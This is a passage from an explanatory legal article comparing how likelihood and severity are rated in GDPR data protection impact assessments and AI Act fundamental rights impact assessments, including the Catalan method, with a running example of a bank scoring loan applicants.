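Multiplying severity by likelihood can also make a grave danger look minor. Suppose one of the bank's applicants is hiding from a violent former partner, and a data leak would reveal the applicant's new address. The bank might rate the severity at 4 and the likelihood at 1, for a risk level of 4. Unwanted advertising that is certain to reach every applicant, with severity 1 and likelihood 4, gets the same score.

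The EDPB says in a footnote that a controller may treat a risk as unacceptable if its potential severity is very high, even if it expects the event to be rare. The applicant could lose their life, and the safety of thousands of others would not make up for that. The bank could therefore require stronger protection for hidden addresses despite the low score.

The footnote says that such a risk "may" be unacceptable, so it does not forbid every processing operation that could conceivably lead to a death. For example, a patient could die if someone altered an allergy in a hospital's records, but hospitals still need records. Under the footnote, however, a low product of likelihood and severity is not enough to make a risk acceptable.

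### Residual risk and Article 36

If the controller finds a risk unacceptable, it has to add measures and then rate the risk that remains, called the residual risk. The EDPB's form has separate columns for residual likelihood and residual severity, which makes it easier to see what a measure has achieved. For example, accepting rent payments as evidence makes wrong refusals less likely, while a fast appeal that lets an applicant get the mortgage before the seller finds another buyer would mostly make them less severe.

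If the residual risk is high, the controller must consult the data protection authority before processing, under Article 36. The article is awkwardly worded, as it requires consultation when a DPIA indicates that the risk would be high "in the absence of measures" by the controller to reduce it. Read literally, this could cover most DPIAs, since a controller usually carries one out because the risk would be high without safeguards.

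Recital 84 supports a narrower reading because it refers to a high risk that the controller cannot mitigate by appropriate measures, given the available technology and the cost. The Working Party's guidelines accordingly require consultation when the residual risk remains high. They give two signs of an unacceptable residual risk: people may suffer consequences that they cannot overcome, or it seems obvious that the risk will occur. The first is close to the French definition of maximum severity. The second is a problem for the bank, which knows that some wrong refusals will happen every year.

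The EDPB's form follows the same reading. At the end, the controller chooses whether to abandon the processing, consult the authority, go ahead, or go ahead subject to conditions. If it cannot reduce the risks to an acceptable level, it must either consult the authority or abandon the processing. In the form, a risk that is still unacceptable counts as one that is still high. If the bank decided that the danger to the applicant in hiding remained unacceptable, it should therefore consult the authority, even though the score is only 4.

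After consultation begins, the authority has eight weeks to give written advice if it thinks the processing would break the GDPR. Rijo notes that it can take six more weeks in complex cases. The authority can also use its other powers, including a ban. A controller that fails to consult when required can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The controller nevertheless decides itself whether the residual risk is high, and therefore whether to consult the authority before processing begins. The bank could avoid consultation by rating a likelihood at 2 instead of 3. An authority that later asked for the DPIA could challenge that rating, so the bank has good reason to record the figures behind it.

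## How likelihood and severity are rated under the AI Act

Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act defines risk. Under Article 3(2), it is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. But Article 27 sets no levels of risk, not even the GDPR's basic distinction between a risk and a high risk, so deployers have to look elsewhere for a method.

### How far Article 3(2) governs a FRIA

The definitions in Article 3 apply throughout the AI Act, and Article 27(1)(d) requires the deployer to set out the "specific risks of harm". A FRIA therefore has to address both probability and severity. If the bank wrote only that some migrants might not get a loan, it would still need to state how likely and how severe that harm is.

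It is less clear that the bank has to grade the risk. Article 9, on providers' risk management, requires the "estimation and evaluation" of risks as a separate step after identifying them. Article 27 does not contain those words. Its opening sentence requires an assessment of the "impact" on fundamental rights, but the Act does not define "impact". The bank could therefore argue that it satisfies point (d) by giving a probability and a severity without assigning a level of risk. For example, it could state that it expects to wrongly refuse about 5% of the recent migrants who apply, and that most of those wrongly refused will have to pay more for a loan elsewhere.

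The wording of point (d) creates another problem, because it covers risks of harm "likely to have an impact" on the groups the deployer has identified. A strict reader might leave out the applicant in hiding whose new address could leak, since a leak is unlikely. It seems better to read "likely" as describing who would feel the harm if it occurred. Otherwise a deployer could dismiss a rare disaster without considering its severity, even though the definition of risk includes both probability and severity.

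*Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) argues that deployers need to rate the level of impact whether or not the AI Act requires it, because they can hardly choose suitable safeguards without knowing how large the impact is. It adds that a deployer can show the safeguards worked only by comparing the level before and after. The paper takes likelihood and severity from Article 3(2) of the AI Act and Article 25(1) of the GDPR, so it treats them as common to both laws.

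### No level at which use must stop

Article 27 omits the rule in Parliament's 2023 version of the AI Act that could block a deployment, so it does not itself prohibit a deployer from going ahead even if the deployer's FRIA describes a grave risk.

Article 26(5), which applies to all deployers of high-risk systems, comes closest to setting a level of risk at which use must stop. A deployer must suspend use, and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, if it has reason to believe that the system may present a risk within the meaning of Article 79(1). That article, which also gives no figure, borrows from product-safety law the concept of a danger greater than people consider reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose.

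Meritxell Borràs, who heads the Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT), takes a stricter view. In Ara's *The Catalan model that should prevent AI from violating your rights*, she says that anyone who detects a significant risk must find a way to eliminate or minimise it. This is sensible advice, but Article 27 does not include it.

### The Catalan method

APDCAT promotes the method that Mantelero and colleagues describe, which builds on Mantelero's 2024 article and an earlier one with Esposito. A working group of Catalan data protection officers developed it further. APDCAT presented it to the Parliament of Catalonia in January 2025 as the first FRIA method in Europe to be applied to specific cases. According to APDCAT's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025), the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities have adopted it.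 The guide nevertheless carries a disclaimer that its contents may not reflect APDCAT's official opinion.

The deployer first fills in a questionnaire about the system and its data, the rights it could affect, the controls already in place and the involvement of the people concerned. If it is clear at this point that nobody could suffer harm, the assessment can end. Mantelero and colleagues expect deployers to add their own questions, because no list could cover every use of AI.

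The deployer then takes each right that the system could affect and rates four things:

| Level | Probability of the harm | Exposure | Gravity | Effort to overcome the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Improbable or highly improbable | Few or very few people | Minor | No real problem, for example time spent correcting information |
| Medium | It may occur | Some people | Significant | Some difficulties, for example extra costs or stress |
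| High | A high probability | Most people | Serious | Serious difficulties, for example economic loss or worsening health |
| Very high | Very likely | Almost everyone | Serious or even irreversible | People cannot overcome it, for example lasting illness or death |

Exposure is a share of the "identified population", the people on whom the deployer might use the system, not the public at large. A bank with 40,000 applicants in a country of ten million therefore cannot rate exposure as low just because most residents never apply. For gravity, the assessor considers how intense the interference with the right is, how long it lasts, what its consequences are, and whether the people affected are vulnerable or dependent. The EDPB's template also treats vulnerability as an aggravating factor, so an assessor who uses both methods should avoid counting it twice.

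The effort column closely resembles the French severity scale for DPIAs, which also rates how well people could recover. The Catalan method adds a separate rating for gravity. A person might easily recover from a grave wrong, such as an unlawful arrest that ends within the hour, and a rating based on recovery alone would make it look trivial.

None of the levels has a percentage attached, and a high probability is hard to distinguish from a very likely harm. Mantelero and colleagues advise assessors to draw on earlier cases, comparable situations and simulations of how people might use the system when rating probability. For severity, they put more weight on legal analysis, especially of how courts have treated similar interferences with the right.

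### How the ratings combine

The deployer combines the ratings in three steps, each with its own four-by-four table:

1. Probability and exposure give likelihood.
2. Gravity and effort give severity.
3. Likelihood and severity give the overall impact on that right, again as low, medium, high or very high.

In the first two tables, two equal ratings produce the same level, so high probability and high exposure give high likelihood. If the ratings differ, the cell shows both labels, such as "low/high", and its colour shows which of the four levels applies. The third table uses only colour. The deployer does not multiply the levels, because they are ranks rather than quantities.

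Risk assessors also use tables with three, five or six levels. Mantelero and colleagues prefer four because people who are unsure tend to choose the middle level, and a four-level scale has none. They add that four levels cover the upper end, where the AI Act focuses, in enough detail without splitting the lower end too finely.

The method does not produce an overall score for a system. If an AI system has a low impact on data protection and a high impact on freedom of expression, the deployer cannot report a medium impact, because a small intrusion on one right does not compensate a person for a serious intrusion on another. Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires a provider to judge whether the "overall residual risk" of its system is acceptable. This is compatible with the method, because the provider can make that judgement without averaging impacts across rights. For example, it could reject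 any system with a high impact on even one right.

Assessors consider competing rights only after rating the risk. In one pilot case, the assessors accepted some impact on students' privacy because of the benefits for education, but did not lower the privacy rating. The paper treats features that the law makes compulsory in a similar way. The deployer still rates the risk, but has to regard it as acceptable to the extent that the system meets the legal requirement.

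Finally, the deployer chooses safeguards, puts them in place and rates each right again. It can repeat this until the residual risk is acceptable, and it must revisit the assessment if the technology or its surroundings change. The method does not define an acceptable level of risk, so it has no clear stopping point either.

### What the pilot cases tested

The working group tried the method on four AI systems from fields in Annex III: a platform that predicts which university students will drop out, a tool that supports decisions about staff, a cancer treatment system that uses medical images, and a voice assistant for older people. APDCAT has since counted five cases. None of the four published cases concerns credit, although one of the guide's five authors works for the Spanish bank CaixaBank and the guide mentions credit scoring to show how altering the algorithm might change a rating.

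The aim was to find out whether organisations could apply the method, not to produce model assessments. In each case an internal expert, usually the data protection officer, drafted the analysis and discussed it with a FRIA specialist. Experts from all the participating organisations then debated it, and the organisation's own experts reviewed it a final time.

The student platform shows what such a discussion can change. Its designers had planned to show students, teachers and tutors colour-coded forecasts of who might drop out. The assessors found possible effects on dignity, privacy, data protection and non-discrimination. As a result:

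- only tutors may see the forecasts for individual students;
- teachers see only class-wide figures, so that they do not unconsciously stigmatise a few weak students;
- students no longer see their own colour, which might have caused stress or anxiety.

The assessors also noticed that the system ignored events such as the death of a close relative. They concluded that the system did not affect the right to education, because it did not restrict anyone's access to a university. But that right arguably also protects a student who stays enrolled and gets poor guidance because of a wrong forecast.

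Mantelero and colleagues' main conclusions from the pilots are that a deployer does not need a long checklist and that people with relevant experience can finish the first round of rating, safeguards and re-rating in two or three three-hour meetings. They infer that a well-designed FRIA is not an excessive burden.

The estimate of six to nine hours is useful, but it covers only the meetings, which several experts attended. The people who designed the method also ran the pilots and judged the results. Their summary reports no test of whether two teams rating the same system separately would reach the same levels. A bank or an authority would most want to know this, because the scale is made up of words like "serious" and "significant".

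### The software

APDCAT has turned the method into a free desktop program and released version 1.0.0 on 7 October 2026. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes the program from its manual. The user describes the system, selects the affected rights, enters the four ratings for each and adds safeguards. The program recalculates the residual risk and exports a report. It runs on the user's own computer without remote connections, so a bank would not have to send details of its scoring model to anyone.

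The program saves clerical work, but the organisation still makes the difficult judgements. APDCAT warns that the results depend on the information and ratings the organisation enters. If the bank enters "low" for the probability of discrimination, the program has no data to check that rating against.

### The research directorate's note

Mantelero's note of May 2026, which the Commission's research directorate published for applicants for EU funding, uses much the same method as the Catalan guide. Rijo reports that researchers rate each right on four levels and weigh the same four factors. They give no numerical score and do not average across rights. Mantelero also led the Catalan work, so the similarity is not independent support for the method.

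The note is not official guidance, so a bank has no duty to follow it. It could still affect researchers because, under its checklist, ethics reviewers should ask for an assessment if a proposal lacks one. Although the note is dated May 2026, it cites websites as accessed between January and May 2024 and does not mention the later amendment to the AI Act's timetable. This matters little for the method, since the amendment left Article 27(1) unchanged.

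For the bank, the annex may be the most useful part. It gives examples of how AI can affect rights in 35 articles of the Charter, and it lists credit scoring among the uses that can affect consumer protection. An assessor who followed it could rate the effect on applicants whom the model misjudged under that heading. This reads Article 38 of the Charter, on consumer protection, broadly, because the article is addressed to policymakers and not to banks.

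### The Commission's draft template

Deployers will eventually have to record their FRIAs in a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps to apply the AI Act. The Commission published a draft on 16 November 2026. According to its announcement, the draft follows the structure of Article 27(1) and uses questions to guide deployers through the article's six elements. It should therefore include questions about the specific risks of harm under point (d), but the announcement does not mention likelihood, severity or levels of risk.

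A draft explanatory notice accompanies the template. The notice's topics, as listed in the announcement, include which deployers must carry out a FRIA, when they must do so, and how this duty relates to the provider's duties. The announcement does not list a rating method.

FRA contributed to the draft, and its 2025 interviews had found no provider or deployer that assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. A template that only repeated the six elements as questions would do little to change that. The questions may still change, because the AI Office invited deployers to test the draft on one of their own systems. The deadline for expressing interest is 4 December 2026.

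The final template will also be available as an automated online tool, and deployers will have to submit the completed template to the market surveillance authority. The bank could still use the Catalan tables to reach its conclusions, but it would have to enter those conclusions in the Commission's template, even if it has no field for them.

### Rating the bank's wrongful refusals

The following ratings are illustrative, and another careful assessor might choose differently. Suppose the model makes mistakes only with applicants who have short credit histories. There are 6,000 of them a year, 1,500 recent migrants and 4,500 others, and the bank wrongly refuses one in fifteen in each group. This gives the 100 wrong refusals among migrants and the 300 among everyone else.

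The bank needs two rules that the Catalan guide does not state in words:

- **Probability:** the bank keeps the percentages from its earlier DPIA rating, so 0.1% up to 2% is medium and 2% to 20% is high. Anything below 0.1% is low.
- **Unequal ratings:** in place of the guide's colours, the example takes the level halfway between the two and rounds up. Medium and high give high, while low and high give medium.

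Everyone with a short credit history counts as potentially affected, which determines exposure. The bank begins with consumer loans. A refused applicant can usually borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, and extra costs are one of the guide's examples of medium effort. If gravity is also medium, so is severity. For simplicity, the table applies the bank's overall error rates to these loans:

| Group taken as the base | Wrong refusals | Probability | Exposure | Likelihood | Overall impact |
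|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40,000 applicants | 1% | Medium | Medium (15% have short histories) | Medium | Medium |
| 2,000 recent migrants | 5% | High | High (75%) | High | High |
| 38,000 other applicants | 0.8% | Medium | Medium (12%) | Medium | Medium |

Every row covers the same model and the same loans. If the bank uses all applicants as its base, it gets almost the same result as for the 38,000 who are not recent migrants, because those 38,000 make up 95% of the total. The phrase "identified population" could refer to either all applicants or only the recent migrants among them. But Article 27(1)(c) requires the deployer to identify the groups the system is likely to affect, which is a good reason to rate the migrants separately.

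Either of two other choices would remove the difference. If the bank took the guide's words in their everyday sense and called a 5% chance improbable, likelihood for the migrants would fall to medium, and so would the overall impact. If it counted as exposed only the people it refuses by mistake, exposure would be low in all three rows, and every result would be medium.

The everyday reading of "improbable" is defensible. The narrow count of exposure is harder to defend, because the guide refers to people who are *potentially* affected. The narrow count also uses the same figure for both probability and exposure. When a bank scores thousands of people, an average migrant's chance of a wrong refusal is 5% because the bank wrongly refuses 5% of migrants.

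### How the result changes with the right

The choice of right alters the harm that the bank has to rate, and often the natural base as well:

| Right in the Charter | Harm | Base | Likelihood | Severity | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination (Article 21) | The bank wrongly refuses migrants six times as often | Recent migrants | High | High | High |
| Consumer protection (Article 38) | A reliable applicant loses a consumer loan | All applicants | Medium | Medium | Medium |
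| Data protection (Article 8) | The bank scores an applicant on a namesake's debt | All applicants | Low | Low | Low |

Severity is high for non-discrimination because the harm falls on a vulnerable group and is hard to challenge without the bank's statistics. For data protection, suppose the bank mixes up four applicants a year, or 0.01%, and only a few applicants share a name with a debtor. If the bank corrects the record and rescores the application within days, the applicant loses little more than the time spent correcting information, which the guide gives as an example of low effort.

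If the bank averaged these three results, its summary would show a medium impact and omit the high impact on migrants. The Catalan method requires the bank to report all three.

The bank should rate mortgages and consumer loans separately, because severity also depends on the type of loan. If an applicant loses a mortgage, and with it a particular home, gravity and effort are both high. The likelihood for all applicants is still medium, but medium likelihood and high severity round up to a high impact on consumer protection.

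### The same refusals on the French scales

On the French scales for DPIAs, the rating depends on the type of loan but not on the applicant's group. In the CNIL's examples, the denial of a commercial service has severity 2 and a lost home loan has severity 3. The bank knows its model will wrongly refuse some applicants every year, so a likelihood of 4 seems right for migrants and all other applicants.

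| Refusal | French severity | French likelihood | Catalan impact on consumer protection, all applicants | Catalan impact on consumer protection, migrants only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer loan | 2 | 4 | Medium | High |
| Mortgage | 3 | 4 | High | High |

This comparison favours the French method by applying it beyond breaches of data security, which are all it normally rates. Its scales rate the refusals as near certain and distinguish losing a home from getting a more expensive loan. But neither scale measures what share of a group suffers the harm, so the bank could complete both ratings without noticing that migrants fare worse. Under the Catalan method, the bank would notice only if it chose migrants as a base. Even then, the mortgage row has the same result for both groups, because four levels are too few to capture every difference.

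Since the EDPB leaves the choice of method to controllers, the bank may use the Catalan ratings in both assessments.

### Rating the safeguards

Suppose the bank accepts rent payments as evidence of reliability, as in the earlier example. Only 450 of the 2,000 migrants now have too little on file. The bank wrongly refuses one in fifteen of these, which is 30 people, or 1.5% of all the migrants. Probability and exposure both fall from high to medium. If the rate for other applicants stays at 0.8%, migrants are wrongly refused about twice as often as other applicants, down from more than six times as often, and the bank might reasonably lower gravity to medium.

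Effort is still high, because a migrant who is refused a loan has no easier way to challenge the decision. Severity therefore rounds up to high, and so does the overall impact on non-discrimination. This rating has not changed, even though 70 fewer people a year lose a loan they would have repaid. To lower it to medium, the bank could add a fast review by a loan officer with the time and authority to reverse the decision.

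## Whether interference with a right can be rated as a risk

After the bank lowered its rating for discrimination to medium, its model would still wrongly refuse migrants about twice as often as other applicants. If the bank could easily have avoided that gap, it may be breaking the law regardless of its rating.

Some lawyers object to rating interference with a right as a risk at all. They argue that a right is either lawfully limited or violated, and that a level of risk does not show which. The objection applies to both the GDPR and the AI Act, since a DPIA and a FRIA both involve likelihood and severity.

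### The test in Article 52(1)

Lawyers call a measure that restricts a right an interference. Many interferences are lawful. For example, a tax office interferes with private life when it reads people's payslips, but it could hardly collect income tax otherwise. Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, an interference is lawful only if it meets all of these conditions:

- **Legal basis:** the law provides for it.
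- **Essence:** it leaves intact the core of the right, which no aim can justify removing.
- **Aim:** it genuinely serves a general interest that the EU recognises, or protects other people's rights and freedoms.
- **Necessity:** no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim as well.
- **Proportionality:** the aim is important enough to justify an interference this serious.

The Court of Justice applied this test in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) to an EU directive that made telecoms companies keep records of whom people contacted, when and from where, for between six months and two years. Because the directive required this, the interference was certain and the Court had no likelihood to estimate. It held that there was an interference whether or not the data were sensitive or anyone had suffered inconvenience. The directive left the essence of the right to private life intact, since companies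 did not keep the content of calls, and it served the fight against serious crime. But it covered practically everyone, including people with no link to crime. The Court declared it invalid because it went beyond what was strictly necessary.

The bank could face a similar problem. Suppose it requires every applicant for a consumer loan to hand over 24 months of account transactions. They all lose some privacy, so the bank rates the likelihood at 4, the highest level. An applicant who gets the loan suffers hardly any inconvenience, so it rates the severity at 1. Multiplying the two gives a score of 4, half of the 8 that the bank treats as high. Now suppose tests show that three months of transactions predict repayment just as well. The bank does not need the other 21 months and has no right to demand them, but the score is still 4.

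A high score doesn't prove that an interference is unlawful either. A court that sends a robber to prison is certain to cause severe harm, but it usually does so lawfully.

The Charter has only a limited effect between private parties. *Contribution to "targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk"* (Calvi, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason to doubt that the Charter is an adequate benchmark for a FRIA. But ordinary legislation imposes similar conditions on a private bank. Under the GDPR, the bank must have a legal basis for processing personal data and use no more data than necessary. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, the financial information a lender uses must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. The Racial Equality Directive (Directive 2000/43/EC) prohibits a neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage,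 unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

### "A risk to a right"

The academic dispute began before the GDPR was law. Van Dijk, Gellert and Rommetveit (2016) argued in *A risk to a right?* that merging risks and rights could change the meaning of both in ways that are hard to predict. They also suggested that DPIAs, as organisations then carried them out, might endanger privacy and data protection.

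In a set of conference slides, *Inroads into DPIA Methodologies*, Gellert and van Dijk (2016) compared how institutions relate risks to rights. A government tends to weigh a right against a danger to the public. A business treats the right as a risk to itself and manages it like any other risk, and Gellert and van Dijk placed the DPIAs of the time in this category. A court starts from the right and treats risk as evidence that the parties can contest.

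They wanted DPIAs to become more like court proceedings, with "judging possible privacy infringements" replacing "calculating privacy risks". The people affected would take part, and the proof required would depend on the severity of the harm, the claimed benefits and the available alternatives. The bank would then need strong evidence that a short credit history predicts default, because migrants lose homes when it is counted against them and their rent payments might be used instead. Unlike a court, however, the bank would not be independent, because it would be judging its own scoring system.

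In another 2016 article, *We Have Always Managed Risks in Data Protection Law*, Gellert argued that the rights-based and risk-based approaches are more alike than their supporters admit. Both balance interests twice and add safeguards at the second stage. In Gellert's account, the rights-based approach manages risks once and for all from the outset, while the risk-based approach adapts to each case. This describes safeguards fairly, but adapting them case by case also gives more discretion to an organisation with a stake in the result.

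Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar, takes a stricter view. According to *Hildebrandt stresses the need to steer free from harm-approach*, a notice from the research project COHUBICOL, she pointed out that the Court of Justice looks for a violation and does not require proof of harm. Mantelero similarly observes that a controller can weaken the protection of personal data just by failing to comply with the GDPR, even if nobody suffers concrete harm. This is why the bank was wrong to rate the 24 months by their consequences in applicants' lives, of which it found almost none.

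### Measuring how serious an interference is

Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, accept that a violation is a yes-or-no matter but argue that interference comes in degrees. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life. Filming them there is more serious, filming them in their living room more serious still, and filming them on the toilet is among the gravest interferences possible.

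The Court of Justice also assesses how serious an interference is. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), another case on communications data, it held that a public interest must be important enough to match the seriousness of the interference. Severity is therefore part of the proportionality test. Malgieri and Santos largely leave likelihood aside, partly because an assessor must identify an interference before estimating how likely it is.

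They criticise existing methods for explaining severity through near-synonyms such as "gravity" and "intensity". The Catalan scales are open to this criticism. Malgieri and Santos propose three groups of criteria instead:

| Group | What the assessor considers | The bank's 24 months of transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | How seriously the law treats the infringement, whether it is reversible, how long it lasts, how far it extends and how many rules it breaks | The bank breaks a basic GDPR principle, for which the higher maximum fines apply, and does so to every applicant |
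| Perception | How society, the groups concerned and individuals see it | Applicants may feel humiliated that the bank can see payments to a clinic or a church |
| Consequences | Money, the number of people affected, well-being and whether the effects are reversible | Small for most applicants |

The assessor rates each criterion as low, medium or high and then judges the interference as a whole, without a formula. The bank could hardly give the 24 months the lowest severity under this method, because it would have to consider more than the consequences.

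But the objective criteria apply to infringements of legal rules. The bank has to decide, or at least guess, whether it is breaking a rule before it can rate how serious the infringement is. The method therefore depends on the legal test and cannot replace it. Malgieri and Santos also concede that counting broken rules can mislead. For example, a controller that does not tell people they can withdraw consent infringes at least four GDPR provisions through that single omission.

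Yeung and Bygrave propose another solution, which treats risk as uncertainty about whether a court would find a violation. An assessor can then rate likelihood even when the interference is certain. The bank knows it will read the transactions, but it may not know whether that is lawful. Malgieri and Santos object that this approach offers little guidance beyond considering how closely a case resembles a clear violation. It could also encourage the bank to estimate its own chances in court instead of what its applicants stand to lose.

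*Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), a toolkit for very large online platforms under the Digital Services Act, combines elements of both approaches. It rates the degree of interference but treats the risk as the possibility that the interference is unjustified, so it includes the steps of a proportionality test.

### A direct legal method

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* proposes assessing effects on rights directly. It contrasts this with its indirect reading of Article 27 of the AI Act, in which the deployer estimates the risk that each use of the system will breach a legal obligation. The direct method relies on proportionality to settle conflicts between rights, and on "defeasible" reasoning, in which new facts can overturn a conclusion.

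Applied to the bank, the method has eight steps:

1. The bank states the system's purpose and field of use, which is scoring loan applicants.
2. It divides this field into scenarios. In one, the model relies on credit history alone, and in the other it also accepts rent payments.
3. It describes the features of each scenario, such as the data and the type of loan.
4. It lists the legal obligations that apply, including those in the GDPR.
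5. It lists the fundamental rights at stake and can break them into parts. The paper divides privacy into data protection, autonomy, confidentiality, dignity and control over personal information.
6. It decides whether each scenario promotes a right, demotes it or does neither. Suppose that relying on credit history alone demotes non-discrimination. Accepting rent payments promotes it but demotes data protection, because the bank sees more of each applicant's finances.
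7. It ranks the rights for the scenario, using proportionality. Suppose it puts non-discrimination above data protection.
8. It works out which right prevails in each scenario, normally the highest-ranked one that the scenario does not demote, and compares the scenarios.

The paper also gives a formula for the comparison. The weight of each right is the number of ranked rights divided by the right's position, so with two rights the first has a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1. The bank adds the weights of the rights that prevail and subtracts the weights of those the scenario demotes:

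| Scenario | Prevailing right | Demoted right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history alone | Data protection (+1) | Non-discrimination (−2) | −1 |
| Rent payments accepted too | Non-discrimination (+2) | Data protection (−1) | +1 |

The result is sensible, and the bank did not have to invent a likelihood for effects it causes by design. The bank can also revise the conclusion. If it learned that many migrants pay rent in cash and have no records, it might no longer find that the second scenario promotes non-discrimination.

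However, the formula has serious weaknesses. It does not distinguish degrees of demotion, so reading one rent payment a month counts the same as reading every transaction. It also lets a gain for one right offset a loss to another, which Mantelero rejects. The second scenario would still score +1 even if the bank collected far more data than it needed.

The rule for choosing the prevailing right is also odd. In one of the paper's examples, a developer trains an AI system on patients' records without their consent during a deadly pandemic. Privacy ranks above public health, but the scenario demotes privacy, so public health prevails. The result describes what the developer did without showing that it was justified. The proportionality analysis has to provide that justification, and the formula has no term for the essence of a right. The paper presents a conceptual framework and leaves the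 full formal model and the algorithms to future work.

### What a rating can do

The case for rating is that organisations and authorities have to set priorities. If the bank identifies thirty possible problems, Article 52(1) has no rule for deciding which to investigate first. Some, such as a leak of the hidden address, may never happen.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that someone has to sort AI systems by risk unless the law imposes the same duties on all of them. They describe this sorting as two balancing exercises, in which lawmakers first weigh the possible harm to rights against the system's purpose, and then weigh the benefit of regulating the system against the cost. For example, the AI Act bans emotion recognition at work but makes an exception for medical and safety reasons.

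They prefer to assess severity first and probability afterwards, rather than simply multiplying the two. They also hold that harm to the core of a right always outweighs the system's purpose. Even then, they allow a very low probability to reduce the level of risk, so that lawmakers might regulate a system instead of banning it. This exception is reasonable for accidents, but it does not apply when a system interferes with the core of a right by design, because the probability is then not low.

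Their argument mostly concerns how the AI Act classifies systems. When lawmakers classified credit scoring as high-risk, they did not decide whether a particular bank treats migrants lawfully. The argument shows that ratings are compatible with rights, but the bank still has to apply the legal test.

Gasiola and colleagues also warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever method gives a convenient result. If a company estimates probability only from harms it has observed, it has a reason to collect little data, because a harm it never records gets a probability of zero. A bank that did not check which applicants were recent migrants could truthfully report that it had found no disparity. Gasiola and colleagues recommend estimating probability in several ways.

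### Whether a low rating can excuse an unlawful interference

The GDPR keeps the question of whether processing is lawful fairly separate from the question of how risky it is. A DPIA must cover necessity and proportionality as well as risk, and the rules on lawful processing apply however low the risk is. In its 2014 statement, which Malgieri and Santos quote, the Article 29 Working Party complained that people "increasingly and wrongly" presented the risk-based approach as an alternative to established rights and principles.

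Security is the one area where a rating does help determine what is lawful. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, so the bank may need less protection against a remote and minor threat than against a likely and serious one. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), on the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. A well-founded low rating can therefore help to defend the bank after an accident. It is no defence for effects that the bank designs, and the EDPB's template puts those effects in the same section as the necessity test.

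The AI Act separates the questions less clearly, since Article 27 has no explicit necessity test. Calvi and colleagues told the Commission that combining probability and severity "may be insufficient" in a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), because rights can conflict and deployers may have to decide which takes priority. They asked for guidance on necessity and proportionality.

Likelihood even affects some of the AI Act's bans. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, but only if it distorts their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A practice that escapes the ban because significant harm is unlikely may still be illegal, because Article 5(8) preserves prohibitions in other EU laws. Likewise, under Recital 63, classifying a system as high-risk does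 not mean its use is lawful under other legislation.

A low risk rating cannot excuse an unlawful interference under either law, and even a small harm can lead to compensation. In *Bindl v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred to a third country. The case arose under the separate data protection rules for EU institutions. Under the GDPR, too, claimants must show damage, but it need not reach a minimum level of seriousness.

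A low rating can, however, keep regulators from noticing an unlawful interference. With a score of 4, the bank could start collecting the 24 months of transactions without consulting the data protection authority. The market surveillance authority would still receive the bank's FRIA results, but it might see little reason to investigate if the FRIA did not discuss necessity.

### Which harms the bank may trade off

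The distinction between rights and other interests affects how a DPIA or a FRIA can assess an effect, as well as how many effects it lists. About 316 of the 400 wrong refusals are unrelated to the disparity, and those applicants have no right to a loan. Suppose a lower cut-off score would spare 100 of them but lead to 250 more defaults, which would raise interest rates for every borrower. The bank may weigh these effects and keep its cut-off, and a rating is well suited to that decision.

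The bank has less freedom with the migrants, because it cannot make up for discriminating against them by charging them lower fees or giving everyone faster decisions. Its commercial interests still carry some weight when it justifies the practice behind the disparity, since Article 16 of the Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business. But those interests cannot justify an unnecessary disadvantage, and no benefit can justify destroying the essence of a right.

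If "rights and freedoms" includes interests such as getting a loan, a DPIA will contain both kinds of harm. By scoring them in a single column, the bank could end up treating them alike and, for example, rank the 316 ordinary refusals above the roughly 84 that result from the disparity because there are more of them. A FRIA limited to Charter rights avoids much of this mixing, but it may leave out the necessity and proportionality test. The protection of those rights depends on that test, which matters more to the migrants than a longer list of harms.

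## What a deployer bound by both laws must do

Neither law stops the bank from preparing its DPIA and FRIA together, so a necessity test it writes for the DPIA can also strengthen the FRIA. Before planning that work, an organisation has to establish which assessments it must carry out.

### Four groups of organisations

| Duty | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The bank that scores loan applicants | It evaluates people from their personal data, and Annex III lists credit scoring |
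| DPIA only | The supermarket chain that ranks job applicants with AI | The ranking is high-risk processing, but Article 27 does not cover ordinary private employers |
| FRIA only | The ambulance service that ranks districts from anonymous totals | A public body uses a listed system without personal data |
| Neither | The city waterworks whose AI controls pumps from pressure readings | The system uses no personal data, and Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure |

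Few organisations will have to carry out only a FRIA. Roccia reports in *A view from Brussels* that Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, made the same point at a 2026 conference in Dublin. The ambulance service, an invented but plausible example, would probably also have to carry out a DPIA if it began to use callers' medical histories.

Small changes can move other organisations between the groups too. If the waterworks added readings from household smart meters, it would be processing personal data and might need a DPIA. Police forces mostly fall under Directive (EU) 2016/680 rather than the GDPR, and Article 27 of that directive also requires a DPIA. The AI Act lets them reuse that DPIA in a FRIA in the same way.

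### Systems already on the market

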